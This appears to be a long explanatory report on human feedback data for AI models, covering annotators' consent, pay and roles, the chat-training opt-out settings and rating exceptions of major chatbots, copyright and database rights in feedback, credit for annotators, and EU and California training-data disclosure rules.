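Annotators consistently say they like the flexibility. In the Oxford Economics survey, 93% agreed that setting their own hours had drawn them to Outlier, almost as many as the 94% who named additional income. Among stay-at-home parents and full-time carers who valued flexibility, 96% said it let them be more available for their families. Industry funded that survey, but TechEquity and the union AWU-CWA heard much the same from their respondents, so the finding is probably sound. Many of those respondents wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved. About a third reported a disability, and some said they couldn't do a conventional job.

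The chapter on the Oxford Economics survey doesn't cover clients, risks or unpaid time, however, so it can't show that consent was informed. The people who value flexibility most may also be the least able to refuse. Mira Wallis, a migration researcher at Humboldt University who has studied data workers, told AlgorithmWatch that for some of them the work is "the best of bad alternatives". She also recalled a woman who listed all the difficulties of platform work, then added that she knew she was free.

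Most people work because they need the money, and few would say that this alone makes their consent worthless, since almost no employment contract would then count. Vendors can't fix a bad labour market, so a fairer test is whether they make it harder to refuse through practices they control, such as suspending people without explanation, leaving qualification time unpaid or requiring people to sign a consent form to keep the job.

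Annotators usually know their task, often don't know what it is for, and in many cases don't know the client. Whether they are free to refuse depends more on the vendor and their own finances than on the kind of work. Collective agreements can make them freer to refuse. Contractors who handle Google's help pages for Accenture negotiated one in 2024 that guarantees 30 days' notice of layoffs and six weeks' severance pay, and bans software that monitors keystrokes and mouse movements. Platforms can also improve their own terms. Elharefa, an Egyptian freelance site, rose from 1 to 8 in the Fairwork ratings after making 14 changes to its terms of service.

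### Are annotators research subjects?

Universities already have a procedure for getting informed consent. A psychologist who wants people to rate pictures normally submits the plan to an institutional review board, a committee that checks whether research treats people ethically. Participants usually learn the study's purpose and risks, and they can stop at any time without penalty. If annotators counted as research participants, they would have a much stronger claim to know the purpose and risks of their work.

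The main US regulation is the Common Rule, which governs research that federal agencies conduct or fund. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A living person is a human subject if a researcher obtains information about them by interacting with them, then uses or analyses it. A person also counts, even without any contact, if a researcher works with private information that identifies them.

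Most annotation cases depend on whether the information is "about" the annotator. Suppose university researchers had paid K-7712, the contributor in the earlier example, to choose between the two answers on reheating rice. If the researchers only want to know which answer is better, the choice is information about the answers, and K-7712's position resembles that of an assistant reading a thermometer. If they want to know whether people who have worked in restaurants judge food safety more strictly, the same choice becomes information about K-7712.

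Some institutions treat all crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, as human subjects, while others treat almost none of them that way. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) argues that the answer depends on whom or what the data and the analysis are each about, so it has to be settled study by study.

Two habits of machine learning research make this difficult. In one project, the same workers often write answers, rate other people's answers and report their own age or politics. Researchers also tend to settle their research questions late and share their data widely, so a dataset collected to study outputs can later be used to study the people who rated them.

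This opens a loophole. Suppose one laboratory collects ratings of political answers along with each rater's party, but analyses only the answers. The raters aren't its human subjects, because its analysis isn't about them. It removes the names and publishes the data, which a second laboratory uses to study how party affects the ratings. The raters aren't that laboratory's human subjects either, because it has never interacted with them and holds nothing that identifies them. If one laboratory had done both parts, it would have been studying human subjects. The raters agreed to judge answers, but the second laboratory is studying their political bias.

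The Common Rule generally doesn't cover commercial feedback that a company collects with its own money to improve a product, because no federal agency is paying and the aim may not be generalisable knowledge. Even inside universities, many surveys that record no identities qualify for an exemption from most of the requirements. Treating annotators as human subjects would leave them better informed, but it would do little about several of the complaints above and might not raise their pay. Review boards worry that high payments might pressure people into taking part, and they don't set a minimum wage or hear appeals against suspensions.

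AI researchers don't reliably report ethics reviews, pay or workers' demographics, even where their own field asks them to. In *The Ethical Ambiguity of AI Data Enrichment* (2023), Hawkins and Mittelstadt compared papers from two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, with papers from psychology and from a major conference on human-computer interaction. Psychology papers that used crowdworkers frequently disclosed these details. Papers at the AI conferences did so far less often, despite similar guidance, and they followed the conferences' rules inconsistently. The comparison covers only published research, and it measures reporting more than conduct, because a paper that omits these details may still rest on properly conducted work.

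### What each role requires

One can also ask what the developer wants from annotators, rather than what the law calls them. Coyne uses the three roles described earlier (extending the designers' judgment, providing evidence and exercising authority) to show how developers should select, instruct and check annotators, but doesn't say what developers owe them in return. Some duties seem to follow, though, because each role only works if annotators know certain things.

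Developers have used more than one of these roles. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They preferred applicants who agreed with them on at least 75% of test items, which suits people hired to extend someone else's judgment. In a 2022 project, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They chose workers for the quality of their conversations rather than their agreement with the researchers, which fits the evidence role better.

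One of Coyne's examples shows how much the role matters. A user asks a chatbot who won the 2020 US presidential election, and annotators judge whether it should answer or decline. The questions in the table adapt Coyne's suggested wording to this case, and the last two columns are inferences.

| Role | What the developer asks | What the annotator needs to know | If annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
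| Extending the designers' judgment | Which response fits company policy? | The policy, and how the company checks their work | The designers may overrule them, but should pay for the time it takes to learn the policy |
| Evidence about facts | Is the answer true, given what you know? | That the company wants their own knowledge | The company checks the sources before it penalises anyone |
| Evidence about public opinion | Would most people in your community want an answer? | That their responses will serve to describe a group, and who will see their background details | The company records the disagreement and penalises nobody |
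| Authority | Should the system be able to give this answer? | Who the developer is, which models the decision governs and how votes count | The agreed voting rule decides, and the developer accepts the result |

Coyne recommends the authority role here. There is a fact about who won, but the public has a claim to be heard on whether a widely used system should refuse to state it. This role also has the strictest requirements for consent. People can't sensibly decide how a system should behave if they don't know what it is or who runs it, so the role is incompatible with code names and secret clients. The annotators would have to be a random or representative group, and the developer would have to consent too, by agreeing in advance to follow a decision it might dislike.

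When a developer collects annotators' responses as evidence of public opinion, it is studying their community, and a response may reveal the annotator's own politics. This again raises the question of whether the research is about the annotators. In this role, annotators are much closer to participants in an opinion poll than to staff, and have a good claim to a poll's protections, including the right to skip a question without losing work.

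An annotator who only applies company policy needs to know less to do the job well. But the developer owes them a clear policy, and it has a particularly weak case for not paying them for training. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, told AlgorithmWatch that what annotators learn in such training is mostly useless outside the project. If so, the developer gets nearly all the benefit. These annotators may also have moral reasons for wanting to know the client's name, since they are asked to apply that company's values.

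Annotators often can't tell which role they have. Coyne points out that annotators instructed to check whether outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" aren't told whether to apply the company's standard, the community's or their own. A former Outlier worker told the union's interviewers that projects were subjective but that the company liked to call them objective. The worker, a business expert, had to appeal after a reviewer without that expertise marked down their answers. Outlier had apparently recruited the worker to provide evidence from their expertise, but then graded the answers as if the reviewer's view were company policy. An annotator in this position hasn't fully understood even the task they agreed to.

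Confusion about roles can also mislead the public. A developer might remove annotators who disagreed with its staff, then advertise that ordinary people shaped its model's values. Coyne compares this to laundering, because responsibility for the model's behaviour appears to pass to the annotators while the developer keeps control. The developer would be using the annotators' names, or at least their numbers, to lend credibility to decisions they had no power to make.

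## What do chat users agree to when they talk to a model or rate an answer?

A chat user who presses thumbs down does much the same job as an annotator but never signs a contract for it. The user accepts the product's general terms when signing up, and a setting in the app then determines whether the company may train on their conversations. On most personal accounts, this setting is on by default.

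At several companies, rating an answer gives the company permission to train on that conversation, even if the user had previously refused training.

### The training setting

*How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) covers six products whose makers collect conversations to improve them: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI. The companies set out their rules in help pages, mainly OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Grok has two sets of rules because xAI runs the Grok app and website (xAI, 2025), while the social network X offers its own version. Microsoft released a new Copilot app with its own privacy page in August 2026. The Copilot rules below are for the older app and still apply to people who haven't updated.

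Meta AI looks the hardest to refuse. According to Proton, which sells privacy software, users can't turn off the assistant in Facebook, WhatsApp or Instagram, and only some countries give people a right to opt out of training. People with that right can use a form to object to Meta using their public posts and their conversations with its AI.

| Product | Training on personal chats | Where to refuse | Older chats | Business accounts |
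|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On | Settings, Data controls, "Improve the model for everyone"; or the privacy portal | Switch covers new chats only | Off by default |
| Claude | User chooses at sign-up or in a pop-up | Privacy Settings | Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training | Off by default, but a rating can release a chat |
| Gemini | On | Gemini Apps activity, "Keep activity" | Switch covers future chats; users can delete old ones unless a reviewer has seen them | Work and school accounts may have different terms |
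| Copilot (older app) | On, except for under-18s and in six countries | Privacy, "Training on conversation activity"; separate switch for voice | Switch covers future chats only | Off |
| Meta AI | On | Objection form, in some countries | Unclear | Messages to businesses that use Meta's AI may help improve it |
| Grok | On | Settings, Data Controls, "Improve the model"; separate setting on X | Switch covers new chats only | Off |

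Users who refuse to let their chats be used for training lose more features in some products than in others. A ChatGPT user can turn off training and keep their chat history. Google controls both with one setting, so a Gemini user who turns off Keep activity also stops saving new chats. They also lose the connection to Google Workspace and the feature that carries out tasks in a remote browser. Google could separate history from training, as OpenAI does, so it is making it harder to refuse than it needs to be.

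Turning off the main training switch also doesn't stop every use of a user's data. OpenAI has separate controls for voice conversations and for the extra context that Codex, its coding agent, collects from a user's working environment. It may also train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme for more sensitive work, even when the switch is off. Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that help enforce its rules. Google can anonymise chats and use the resulting data to improve its services, whatever settings a user chooses. Microsoft reserves the right to use opted-out chats for "other general product or system improvements".

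Staying signed out keeps chats out of training in some products but limits users' ability to refuse training in others. Microsoft doesn't train on the chats of people who use Copilot without an account. OpenAI lets signed-out users turn training off, but saves the choice only in the browser they used. xAI gives signed-out Grok users in some regions outside the EU and the UK no way to refuse training.

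Most of these switches don't offer even the mildest form of withdrawal described earlier, in which a developer leaves a person's existing records out of later training runs. If someone turns off training in ChatGPT today, OpenAI promises not to train on their new conversations, but it doesn't promise to leave last year's out of a model it trains next year. To keep those out, the user has to delete them.

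In Microsoft's *You're in charge of your Copilot experience* (2025), opting out excluded "past, present, and future conversations", and the company said the change would take effect throughout its systems within 30 days. Its later pages for the older app mention only future conversations. Microsoft presumably could find and exclude old chats in early 2025, so the narrower promise is probably not technically necessary.

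### The feedback exception

Suppose a ChatGPT user turned off training on their chats in January. In March they paste their tenancy agreement into a chat, describe a dispute with their landlord and ask many questions about notice periods. The twelfth answer gives the wrong period.

1. The user presses thumbs down under that answer.
2. OpenAI treats the click as feedback the user has chosen to give, which the January setting doesn't cover.
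3. OpenAI may now train on the whole conversation, including the eleven answers the user didn't rate and, presumably, the tenancy agreement.
4. The setting stays off, so the user's next conversation is out of bounds again until they rate something in it.

The rule appears on the data controls page and in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, which refers to "the entire conversation associated with that feedback". A thumbs up has the same effect. OpenAI's developer help page *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* shows a ChatGPT feedback form with a note that the company may use the current chat for training. A user who reads the note before sending the form knows roughly what they are agreeing to.

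When a user rates an answer, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years, along with any custom styles or preferences the user has set. It de-links the feedback from the user's ID before using it, and may then use it to train models, do research and study how people behave. It leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user has copied it into the chat.

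When someone with the Keep activity setting off submits feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploads and data from connected apps. A person who asks about a rash in the morning and submits feedback about a bad recipe that evening may therefore send Google both conversations. Trained reviewers read the material, and Google keeps what they have reviewed for up to three years, disconnected from the person's account.

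| Product | How long the company keeps chats | Who may read them | What a rating releases after opting out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; longer if already de-identified | Authorised staff and contractors, but not for model improvement after opting out | The whole conversation |
| Claude | 30 days, or five years if the user allows training | Safety review of flagged chats | The whole conversation, for up to five years |
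| Gemini | 18 months unless the user changes it; 72 hours with Keep activity off; three years if reviewed | Staff and contractors read a subset | The last 24 hours of chats |
| Copilot (older app) | 18 months | Staff may read some chats; no opt-out | No exception in its training rules |
| Meta AI | Users can delete chats | Moderators may read chats, according to Proton | Feedback on AI chats with businesses may improve Meta's AI |
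| Grok | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; longer if already de-identified | A limited number of authorised staff | The feedback (xAI) or the whole conversation (X) |

Although Copilot has no such exception, Microsoft's operations teams do review the feedback people submit in the new app, according to *Transparency Note for Microsoft Copilot (for individuals)* (Microsoft, 2026).

A thumbs down is useless for training without the prompt and the answer, and the prompt for a later answer in a chat includes everything that came before it. Someone who reports a mistake probably also wants the company to fix it. These are good reasons to use the conversation up to the rated answer, but weaker reasons to use what the person types afterwards, and weaker still to collect their other chats from the same day.

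OpenAI has a narrower design for business customers. In the Playground, a page where developers try out its models, the thumbs down button appears only after the organisation's owner enables it. A member who clicks it can choose to share the conversation up to that point. Nothing obvious prevents OpenAI from offering the same choice in ChatGPT. For now, a ChatGPT user can get a similar result by repeating the question in a new chat, without the tenancy agreement, and rating the answer there.

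Business accounts also raise the question of whose permission counts. The commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that Anthropic won't train on chats by default, but may train on a chat if an employee rates an answer in it. The employee may have no authority to release what the chat contains. Owners of Team and Enterprise plans can switch the rating buttons off, but they have to know that a rating can let Anthropic train on the chat. OpenAI's Playground has a safer default, because nobody in the organisation can share a rated conversation until an owner has agreed.

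### Edits, retries and accepted code

Ratings and side-by-side choices are explicit feedback, because the user means to judge the answer. Users also give implicit feedback, without meaning to, when they ask for another attempt, rewrite a paragraph the model drafted, or accept one code suggestion and delete the next. A developer could turn this behavior into a preference record of the kind described earlier by treating the answer a user kept as chosen and the one they replaced as rejected. That record is less reliable than a rating, since people also retry out of curiosity.

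No company in the table has a separate switch for implicit feedback. The main setting most likely covers implicit feedback given inside a conversation, because a user's complaint, such as "no, shorter", and the model's new answer are both part of the chat. Anthropic's setting covers coding sessions as well as chats. That should include the code a user accepts or rejects, though the company doesn't say so explicitly.

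It is harder to tell whether an opt-out covers clicks that leave no text. Google counts product usage as part of the activity that its main setting controls, but it also collects interaction logs and, until people delete their accounts, keeps information about how often they use Gemini. X is unusually open about a gap in its opt-out, which doesn't stop Grok from learning from people's interactions when Grok powers other features, such as recommendations. Someone who refuses training on their chats may therefore still help train Grok through what they read and skip.

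Oddly, an opted-out ChatGPT user who presses thumbs down releases the conversation for training, while one who asks for a better answer without rating the first does not, although both have told OpenAI that the answer was poor. Choosing between two answers shown side by side probably counts as feedback too, since OpenAI gives thumbs only as an example. If so, this exception to the opt-out is harder to defend for side-by-side choices. Users decide for themselves to press a thumb, but the company puts the two answers on the screen, and a user may pick one just to get on with the conversation.

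### What de-linking protects

Anthropic de-links a rating from the user's account and promises not to combine it with the user's other conversations. For business accounts, it also removes the customer's ID. Google disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to outside reviewers. This makes it much harder for a reviewer to look up who wrote a chat or to build a profile of one person across many chats.

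De-linking doesn't change what the person wrote. The tenancy agreement in the example would still name the tenant and give an address after OpenAI had removed the account number. The companies therefore clean the text too. OpenAI takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data, and Anthropic filters or obscures sensitive data. Microsoft removes names, phone numbers and addresses and blurs faces in uploaded images. Software can find a phone number fairly easily, but it may miss that a town, a job and a rare illness together identify one person.

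Records are also hard to delete once they have been separated from a user's account. When Gemini users delete their activity, the chats that reviewers have already seen are not deleted. Google keeps them for up to three years "because they aren't connected to your Google Account". OpenAI and xAI make similar exceptions. OpenAI deletes a chat within 30 days of a request unless it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account.

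A user can't tell from any of this whether they are still in time to withdraw. OpenAI doesn't say how soon it de-identifies a conversation, and Anthropic says only that it does so before use. Anthropic's page on training also doesn't describe a way to take a rating back.

### Anthropic's change in 2025

Until August 2025, Anthropic didn't train its models on ordinary consumer chats, unlike its main competitors. It then announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that users of its Free, Pro and Max plans could allow this training. Business, government and education customers kept their existing terms.

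New users choose during sign-up. Existing users saw a pop-up and had until 8 October 2025 to accept the new terms and make a choice. After that date, they couldn't continue using Claude until they did. The new rules applied only to new or resumed chats.

Under the change, Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if they refuse. It keeps ratings for five years in either case, so a user who refused training in the pop-up and later pressed thumbs down would let Anthropic keep that conversation for five years.

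In principle, this was better than a silent opt-out because everyone was asked. The criticism was mostly about the pop-up itself. TechCrunch reported that it had a large "Accept" button, with a much smaller training switch underneath that was already set to on. A person who clicked the button to get back to work accepted the new terms and allowed training with the same click. Anthropic could have avoided the problem with two equal buttons, one for each answer, so that people who allowed training had at least selected that answer.

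Anthropic said it expected real conversations to help its safety systems detect harmful content while flagging fewer harmless chats, and to make later models better at coding, analysis and reasoning. It said the longer storage would support both aims. Preference training alone doesn't easily explain keeping data for five years, since preference data loses much of its value as models change. Safety work may be a better reason, because some kinds of misuse develop slowly and examples of old scams can still help train a classifier.

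### What users know about the controls

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King and colleagues at Stanford compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. The policies often left out essential information about what the companies did with the data. The researchers studied only the policies, so they couldn't tell whether a company uses all the data its policy allows. Ordinary users have even less information, and few will compare several documents before using a chatbot.

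Companies could test consent more directly by asking users whether they know about the setting and counting how many have turned it off. They must already have the count, but their help pages don't give it. If 95% of users left training on, they might be happy to help, or they might never have opened the menu. A company could find out by asking a random sample of them what they believe their setting is.

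In September 2026, some users on the forum Hacker News reported that OpenAI's switch for training on their chats had turned back on after they turned it off, in some cases following an app update or a new subscription. *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), an account of the dispute on the anonymous blog The AI Downside, notes that others, several of them in the EU, said theirs had stayed off for months or years. An OpenAI employee replied that the company takes "painstaking care" to respect people's privacy, but didn't explain the reports.

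The thread doesn't show how often this happens, or that it happens at all, since people with a complaint are the ones who post. Some cases may have an innocent cause. For example, OpenAI saves a signed-out user's choice only in that browser, so a person who turned training off while signed out could later find it on in their account. A software fault is also possible. OpenAI could settle most of these disputes by showing each user a dated list of changes to the setting.

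Users can opt out of training in either ChatGPT's settings or OpenAI's privacy portal, and the company's documentation confirms that one is enough. A developer had argued that OpenAI might keep training on people who had used only one of them, but Thomas Sottiaux of OpenAI called this "flatly false". Still, a user who has learned that voice, Codex and ratings all have their own rules could reasonably suspect another exception.

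### The case for training by default

In August 2024, Microsoft announced in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* that it would start training on Copilot chats. It argued that real conversations offer more breadth and diversity than other data. It also said that models can pick up local references and colloquial phrases from these conversations, and can learn from large numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that wants people always to be able to opt out, also accepts in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that these tools tend to improve with more data.

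An opt-out can represent a product's users much better than an opt-in. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users are programmers, and that 20% of the programmers and 5% of everyone else ever change a privacy setting. Under an opt-in, 40 programmers and 40 others join, so programmers make up half of the contributors but only a fifth of the users. Under an opt-out, the same 80 people leave, and programmers make up 160 of the remaining 920, or about 17%.

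A developer could correct the opt-in sample by counting each non-programmer four times as heavily, which brings programmers back to a fifth of the weighted total. This only works if the people in each group who agreed resemble those who didn't. Even then, 40 people know fewer local phrases than 760, and weighting can't add the missing ones. The developer could also pay a representative group of users to take part.

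The argument is weaker for ratings, though. Rating an answer is optional, so ratings come only from users who choose to give them, whatever the company's default. A default that lets the company read everyone's chats doesn't make those users more typical of the public, which is a problem if the aim is to learn what the whole public prefers.

Microsoft's exclusions also fit poorly with its argument for broad data. It doesn't train on Copilot chats from Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea or Vietnam, though a model trained mostly on American chats might well need the languages and local references of those places. Microsoft says it is expanding gradually to make sure it complies with local privacy laws. That is a sensible reason, but it means Microsoft accepts less breadth when the law requires it, and it can evidently still run Copilot in some of those countries without the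 data.

The safety argument supports a narrower permission than training on everyone's chats by default. Systems that detect abuse need examples of it, and someone planning a scam can opt out of training as easily as anyone else. Anthropic has therefore given itself permission to train its safeguards on flagged chats whatever the user chose, and OpenAI's Daybreak rule works similarly. These systems also need many harmless chats to learn what not to flag, but a company could probably get enough of those from people who agree to share them.

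Businesses get the opposite default. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't train on business customers' data unless the customer shares it, although companies' chats would presumably help models at least as much as individuals' chats. People who pay for ChatGPT Plus or Pro still start with training turned on, so price alone doesn't explain the difference. Organisations have trade secrets to protect and lawyers to read the terms, and they can take a large contract elsewhere. An individual who tells a chatbot about an illness may care just as much about confidentiality but has far less bargaining power.

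Google doesn't use people's audio recordings, or the videos and screens they share in live conversations, to improve its services unless they opt in. In Europe, its legal ground for this use is consent, while for ordinary chats it relies on its own "legitimate interests". A written chat about an illness can be as private as a voice recording, so it is hard to see why Google asks permission only for the recording.

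In 2024, Microsoft announced that it would notify people, wait at least 15 days and then begin training on the chats of everyone who hadn't opted out. The announcement ended with the promise that "we will always ask first". The notice gives attentive users a fair chance to refuse, but someone who missed it was never asked in any ordinary sense.

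## Who owns a judgment, and who gets credit for it?

Annotators' contracts usually transfer all rights in their work, but for most feedback there is probably no right to transfer. Copyright protects the way a person expresses something and leaves facts and opinions free for anyone to use. A choice between two answers is an opinion with almost no expression. Credit doesn't depend on ownership, and a few developers have thanked people for work those people don't own.

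### Copyright, from a click to a full answer

In the United States, a work gets copyright if a person created it independently and with at least a little creativity. The Supreme Court set this test in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), when it refused to protect the alphabetical listings in a telephone directory. The EU's Court of Justice requires a work to be its author's "own intellectual creation", which means the author must have made free and creative choices. Neither system grants copyright for hard work alone.

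K-7712's choice of answer A in the rice example almost certainly fails both tests. K-7712 had only two options, both written by a model. If K-7712 could own the statement that A is better, nobody else could express the same view. Detailed instructions weaken the claim further because they leave the annotator few free choices.

A five-point rating leaves slightly more room for a copyright claim. American courts have occasionally protected numbers that express a judgment. In *CDN v. Kapes* (1999), a federal appeals court held that a newsletter's estimates of coin prices were original because the publisher had weighed evidence to reach each one. Another appeals court refused in 2007 to protect the settlement prices of the New York Mercantile Exchange. Picking a number on somebody else's five-point scale takes much less judgment than valuing a coin. An expert might have an arguable claim to a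 collection of a few thousand ratings, but has almost no claim to a single score.

Copyright becomes realistic once a contributor writes out a reason. K-7712's comment, "B could make someone ill", is still too short and factual to qualify, and the US Copyright Office doesn't register short phrases. The EU has no minimum length. In *Infopaq* (2009), the Court of Justice accepted that 11 words from a newspaper article could be protected if they expressed the author's own intellectual creation. A paragraph on why answer B misunderstands how bacteria survive cooking would probably be protected in both the US and the EU.

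One American ruling involved workers in a position close to that of expert annotators. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), a federal judge held that the short summaries of court decisions in Westlaw, a legal database, were original and that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by using them to build a competing AI search tool. Ross appealed. The copyright belonged to Thomson Reuters, which brought the case, rather than to the editors who wrote the summaries.

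Annotators also write complete answers for a model to imitate. Copyright would almost certainly protect the wording of an original explanation of how to store and reheat rice, but not the safety advice in it. If the annotator started from a model's draft, US law protects only what the annotator added, so light editing may get very little protection.

### Who owns the parts that copyright protects

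By default, a freelancer who writes an answer owns it, whereas a US employer owns its employees' work. The rules on employees vary between EU countries. American freelancers can transfer their copyright only in a signed document, but a federal appeals court held in 2013 that clicking a button can count as signing. German authors can't assign their copyright at all, though they can grant someone a permanent and exclusive right to use the work. These differences presumably explain why Outlier's terms include a perpetual licence in case the copyright assignment fails.

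US law also lets authors cancel a copyright assignment after 35 years, even if the contract calls it irrevocable. An annotator who assigned an answer in 2026 could take the copyright back in 2061, when the answer will presumably be worthless as training data. The rule doesn't apply to works made for hire, which gives vendors another reason to use that label when they can.

Chat users more often give permission to use their feedback than sign over ownership of it. ConductAtlas' *Feedback Grants Unrestricted Use Rights* reproduces a clause from Anthropic's consumer terms of May 2026 that lets the company use feedback "however we choose" without paying for it. Suppose a novelist pastes in a chapter and presses thumbs up under the model's comments. Copyright doesn't protect the click, but Anthropic also receives the chapter as part of the rated conversation. The novelist still owns the chapter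 and can publish it, but Anthropic may use it too. The clause sets no limit on that use and gives the novelist no right to credit. ConductAtlas notes that data protection law may narrow this permission in practice.

Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses, goes further than Anthropic. Its customers assign all their rights in any feedback or suggestions about its services.

### The EU's database right

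A dataset can have an owner even if nobody owns any single record in it. Since 1996, EU law has given a separate right, which requires no creativity, to database makers who invest substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. The maker can stop others from copying or reusing all or a substantial part of the database for 15 years, and a substantial new investment can start a fresh term.

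The right belongs to whoever takes the initiative and bears the risk of investing, and the directive's preamble expressly excludes subcontractors. Suppose an Irish vendor pays 500 freelancers a total of €400,000 for 100,000 comparisons. The freelancers supply every judgment in the database, but the vendor takes the financial risk and is the only possible maker. If the same 500 people formed a cooperative, financed the project and sold the results, the cooperative could hold the right.

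However, a 2004 Court of Justice ruling on British horse-racing lists weakens the vendor's claim. The court held that only money spent on finding and collecting existing data counts towards the investment, not money spent on creating data. A vendor that commissions new comparisons looks like a creator, though it could reply that annotators create the judgments and it only gathers them. A company that collects ratings its users would have given anyway has a better argument. The court appears not to have ruled on preference data.

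Companies based outside the EU generally can't hold the EU's database right, although a European subsidiary might. The United States has no equivalent. An American compiler can claim a narrow copyright in how it selected and arranged the records, but a developer that keeps the only copy has little need for that protection.

### Named annotators, named vendors and nobody

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), thanks about 40 annotators by name. OpenAI had found them through the freelance site Upwork and through Scale AI, so using a vendor didn't prevent it from naming them. Meta's Llama 2 paper (2023) thanks its annotators as a group but names the staff who organised the annotation.

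The Aya project came closer to treating contributors as authors. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, ran it through its non-profit research lab to collect training data in languages that other datasets neglected. Nearly 3,000 volunteers from 119 countries wrote and edited about 204,000 prompts and answers in 65 languages. The 2024 paper on the dataset has about thirty authors, including community volunteers as well as Cohere staff, so at most about one contributor in a hundred was named as an author. This may be a fair limit, since scientific authors normally help write a paper and take responsibility for its contents, but even Aya relied mainly on other kinds of recognition.

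Developers of recent models tend to name a vendor at most. Lambert identifies NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent human preference datasets released for models. NVIDIA credits Scale AI as its partner on one of them, HelpSteer2, but doesn't name the annotators. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) refers only to "our vendors".

### Credit for a group

Researchers have also designed standard forms that describe annotators without naming them. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Gebru and colleagues first released in 2018, is a questionnaire for a dataset's makers. It covers who collected the data and how much they earned. If the data relates to people, it covers whether those people consented and can revoke their consent.

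Bender and Friedman's *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018) adds the annotators' age, gender, native language and training to a dataset's documentation, because these may affect how they read a text. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz and colleagues, 2022) covers annotation in the most detail. It includes questions about how the dataset's makers worded the task, why they chose a particular platform, what they did about disagreement, and whether annotators can withdraw their data after release.

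With a form like this, a vendor could record that 500 people in Ireland compared the answers about rice, at a stated hourly rate and under version 4 of its terms. A buyer could then judge whether those people suited the task, which matters most if the developer wants evidence about what a community thinks. K-7712 benefits much less, since one of 500 anonymous contributors can't use the datasheet as a credit on a CV. These forms are also voluntary, so a vendor with bad terms can leave them blank.

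### What the EU and California make developers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, including alignment. Hugging Face's earlier proposal, *EU Training Data Transparency*, listed data bought from data workers among the types that need their own kind of documentation. The Commission instead placed human-labelled datasets and human data for reinforcement learning under "other sources", along with digitised paper documents.

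The table compares the template with OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra and with Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

| Subject | What the template requires | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User data | Yes or no, and a general description of the services | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings | Yes, from chats and coding sessions, if users allow it or submit feedback |
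| Ratings | No separate question | Only through a linked help page | Mentions thumbs and feedback buttons |
| Paid annotation | A narrative description | "OpenAI and our vendors create data", with an example about experienced professionals | No mention |
| Vendors | Names of private datasets, if publicly known | None named | None named |
| Annotators' number, pay and terms | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

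Anthropic discloses that it trained on "preference data", but not whose preferences they were. This isn't necessarily a breach, because under the template, developers must report each dataset in only one category. Anthropic may have counted commissioned annotation among the private datasets it obtained from third parties, which it describes in one vague sentence. Its privacy policy, as excerpted by ConductAtlas, does list "crowd workers" as a source of training data. Anthropic also states in the summary that it may train on its employees' use of unreleased models, so its staff may be contributors too.

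The template has one question about whether the company trained the model on data from users' interactions with it, and another about interactions with the company's other products. Anthropic ticked "yes" for both. OpenAI ticked "no" for GPT-6 Astra and "yes" for its other products, presumably because people were talking to earlier models when it collected the chats. A reader who looked only at the first answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI doesn't train on conversations.

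OpenAI used exactly the same wording about human-made data in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) and in its summary for GPT-6 Astra, a model that reached the EU market almost nine months later. It updated other entries, such as the dates of its web crawling, but outsiders can't tell from the two summaries whether its use of annotators changed.

AIAL, a research group in Dublin, grades the summaries. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* counts 80 summaries and, on a preliminary analysis, 46 models that lack a required one. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Claude Opus 5 received a C and a D+, and AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) criticises Anthropic for not listing the services that supplied user data. The Swiss AI Initiative earned an A and an A+ for its Apertus model, so the template evidently allows a much more informative answer. However,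 these grades cover all training data, and a developer could get an A without identifying its annotators.

The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AIAL, citing the news outlet Euractiv, reports that the office is investigating compliance. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. The office will not check whether a developer used any particular piece of content, so contributors can't use this process to find out whether their work went into a model.

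California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under Civil Code section 3111, developers must disclose 12 items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and the "types of labels used". For preference data, a label might be "answer A is better". Developers don't have to disclose who attached the labels or on what terms.

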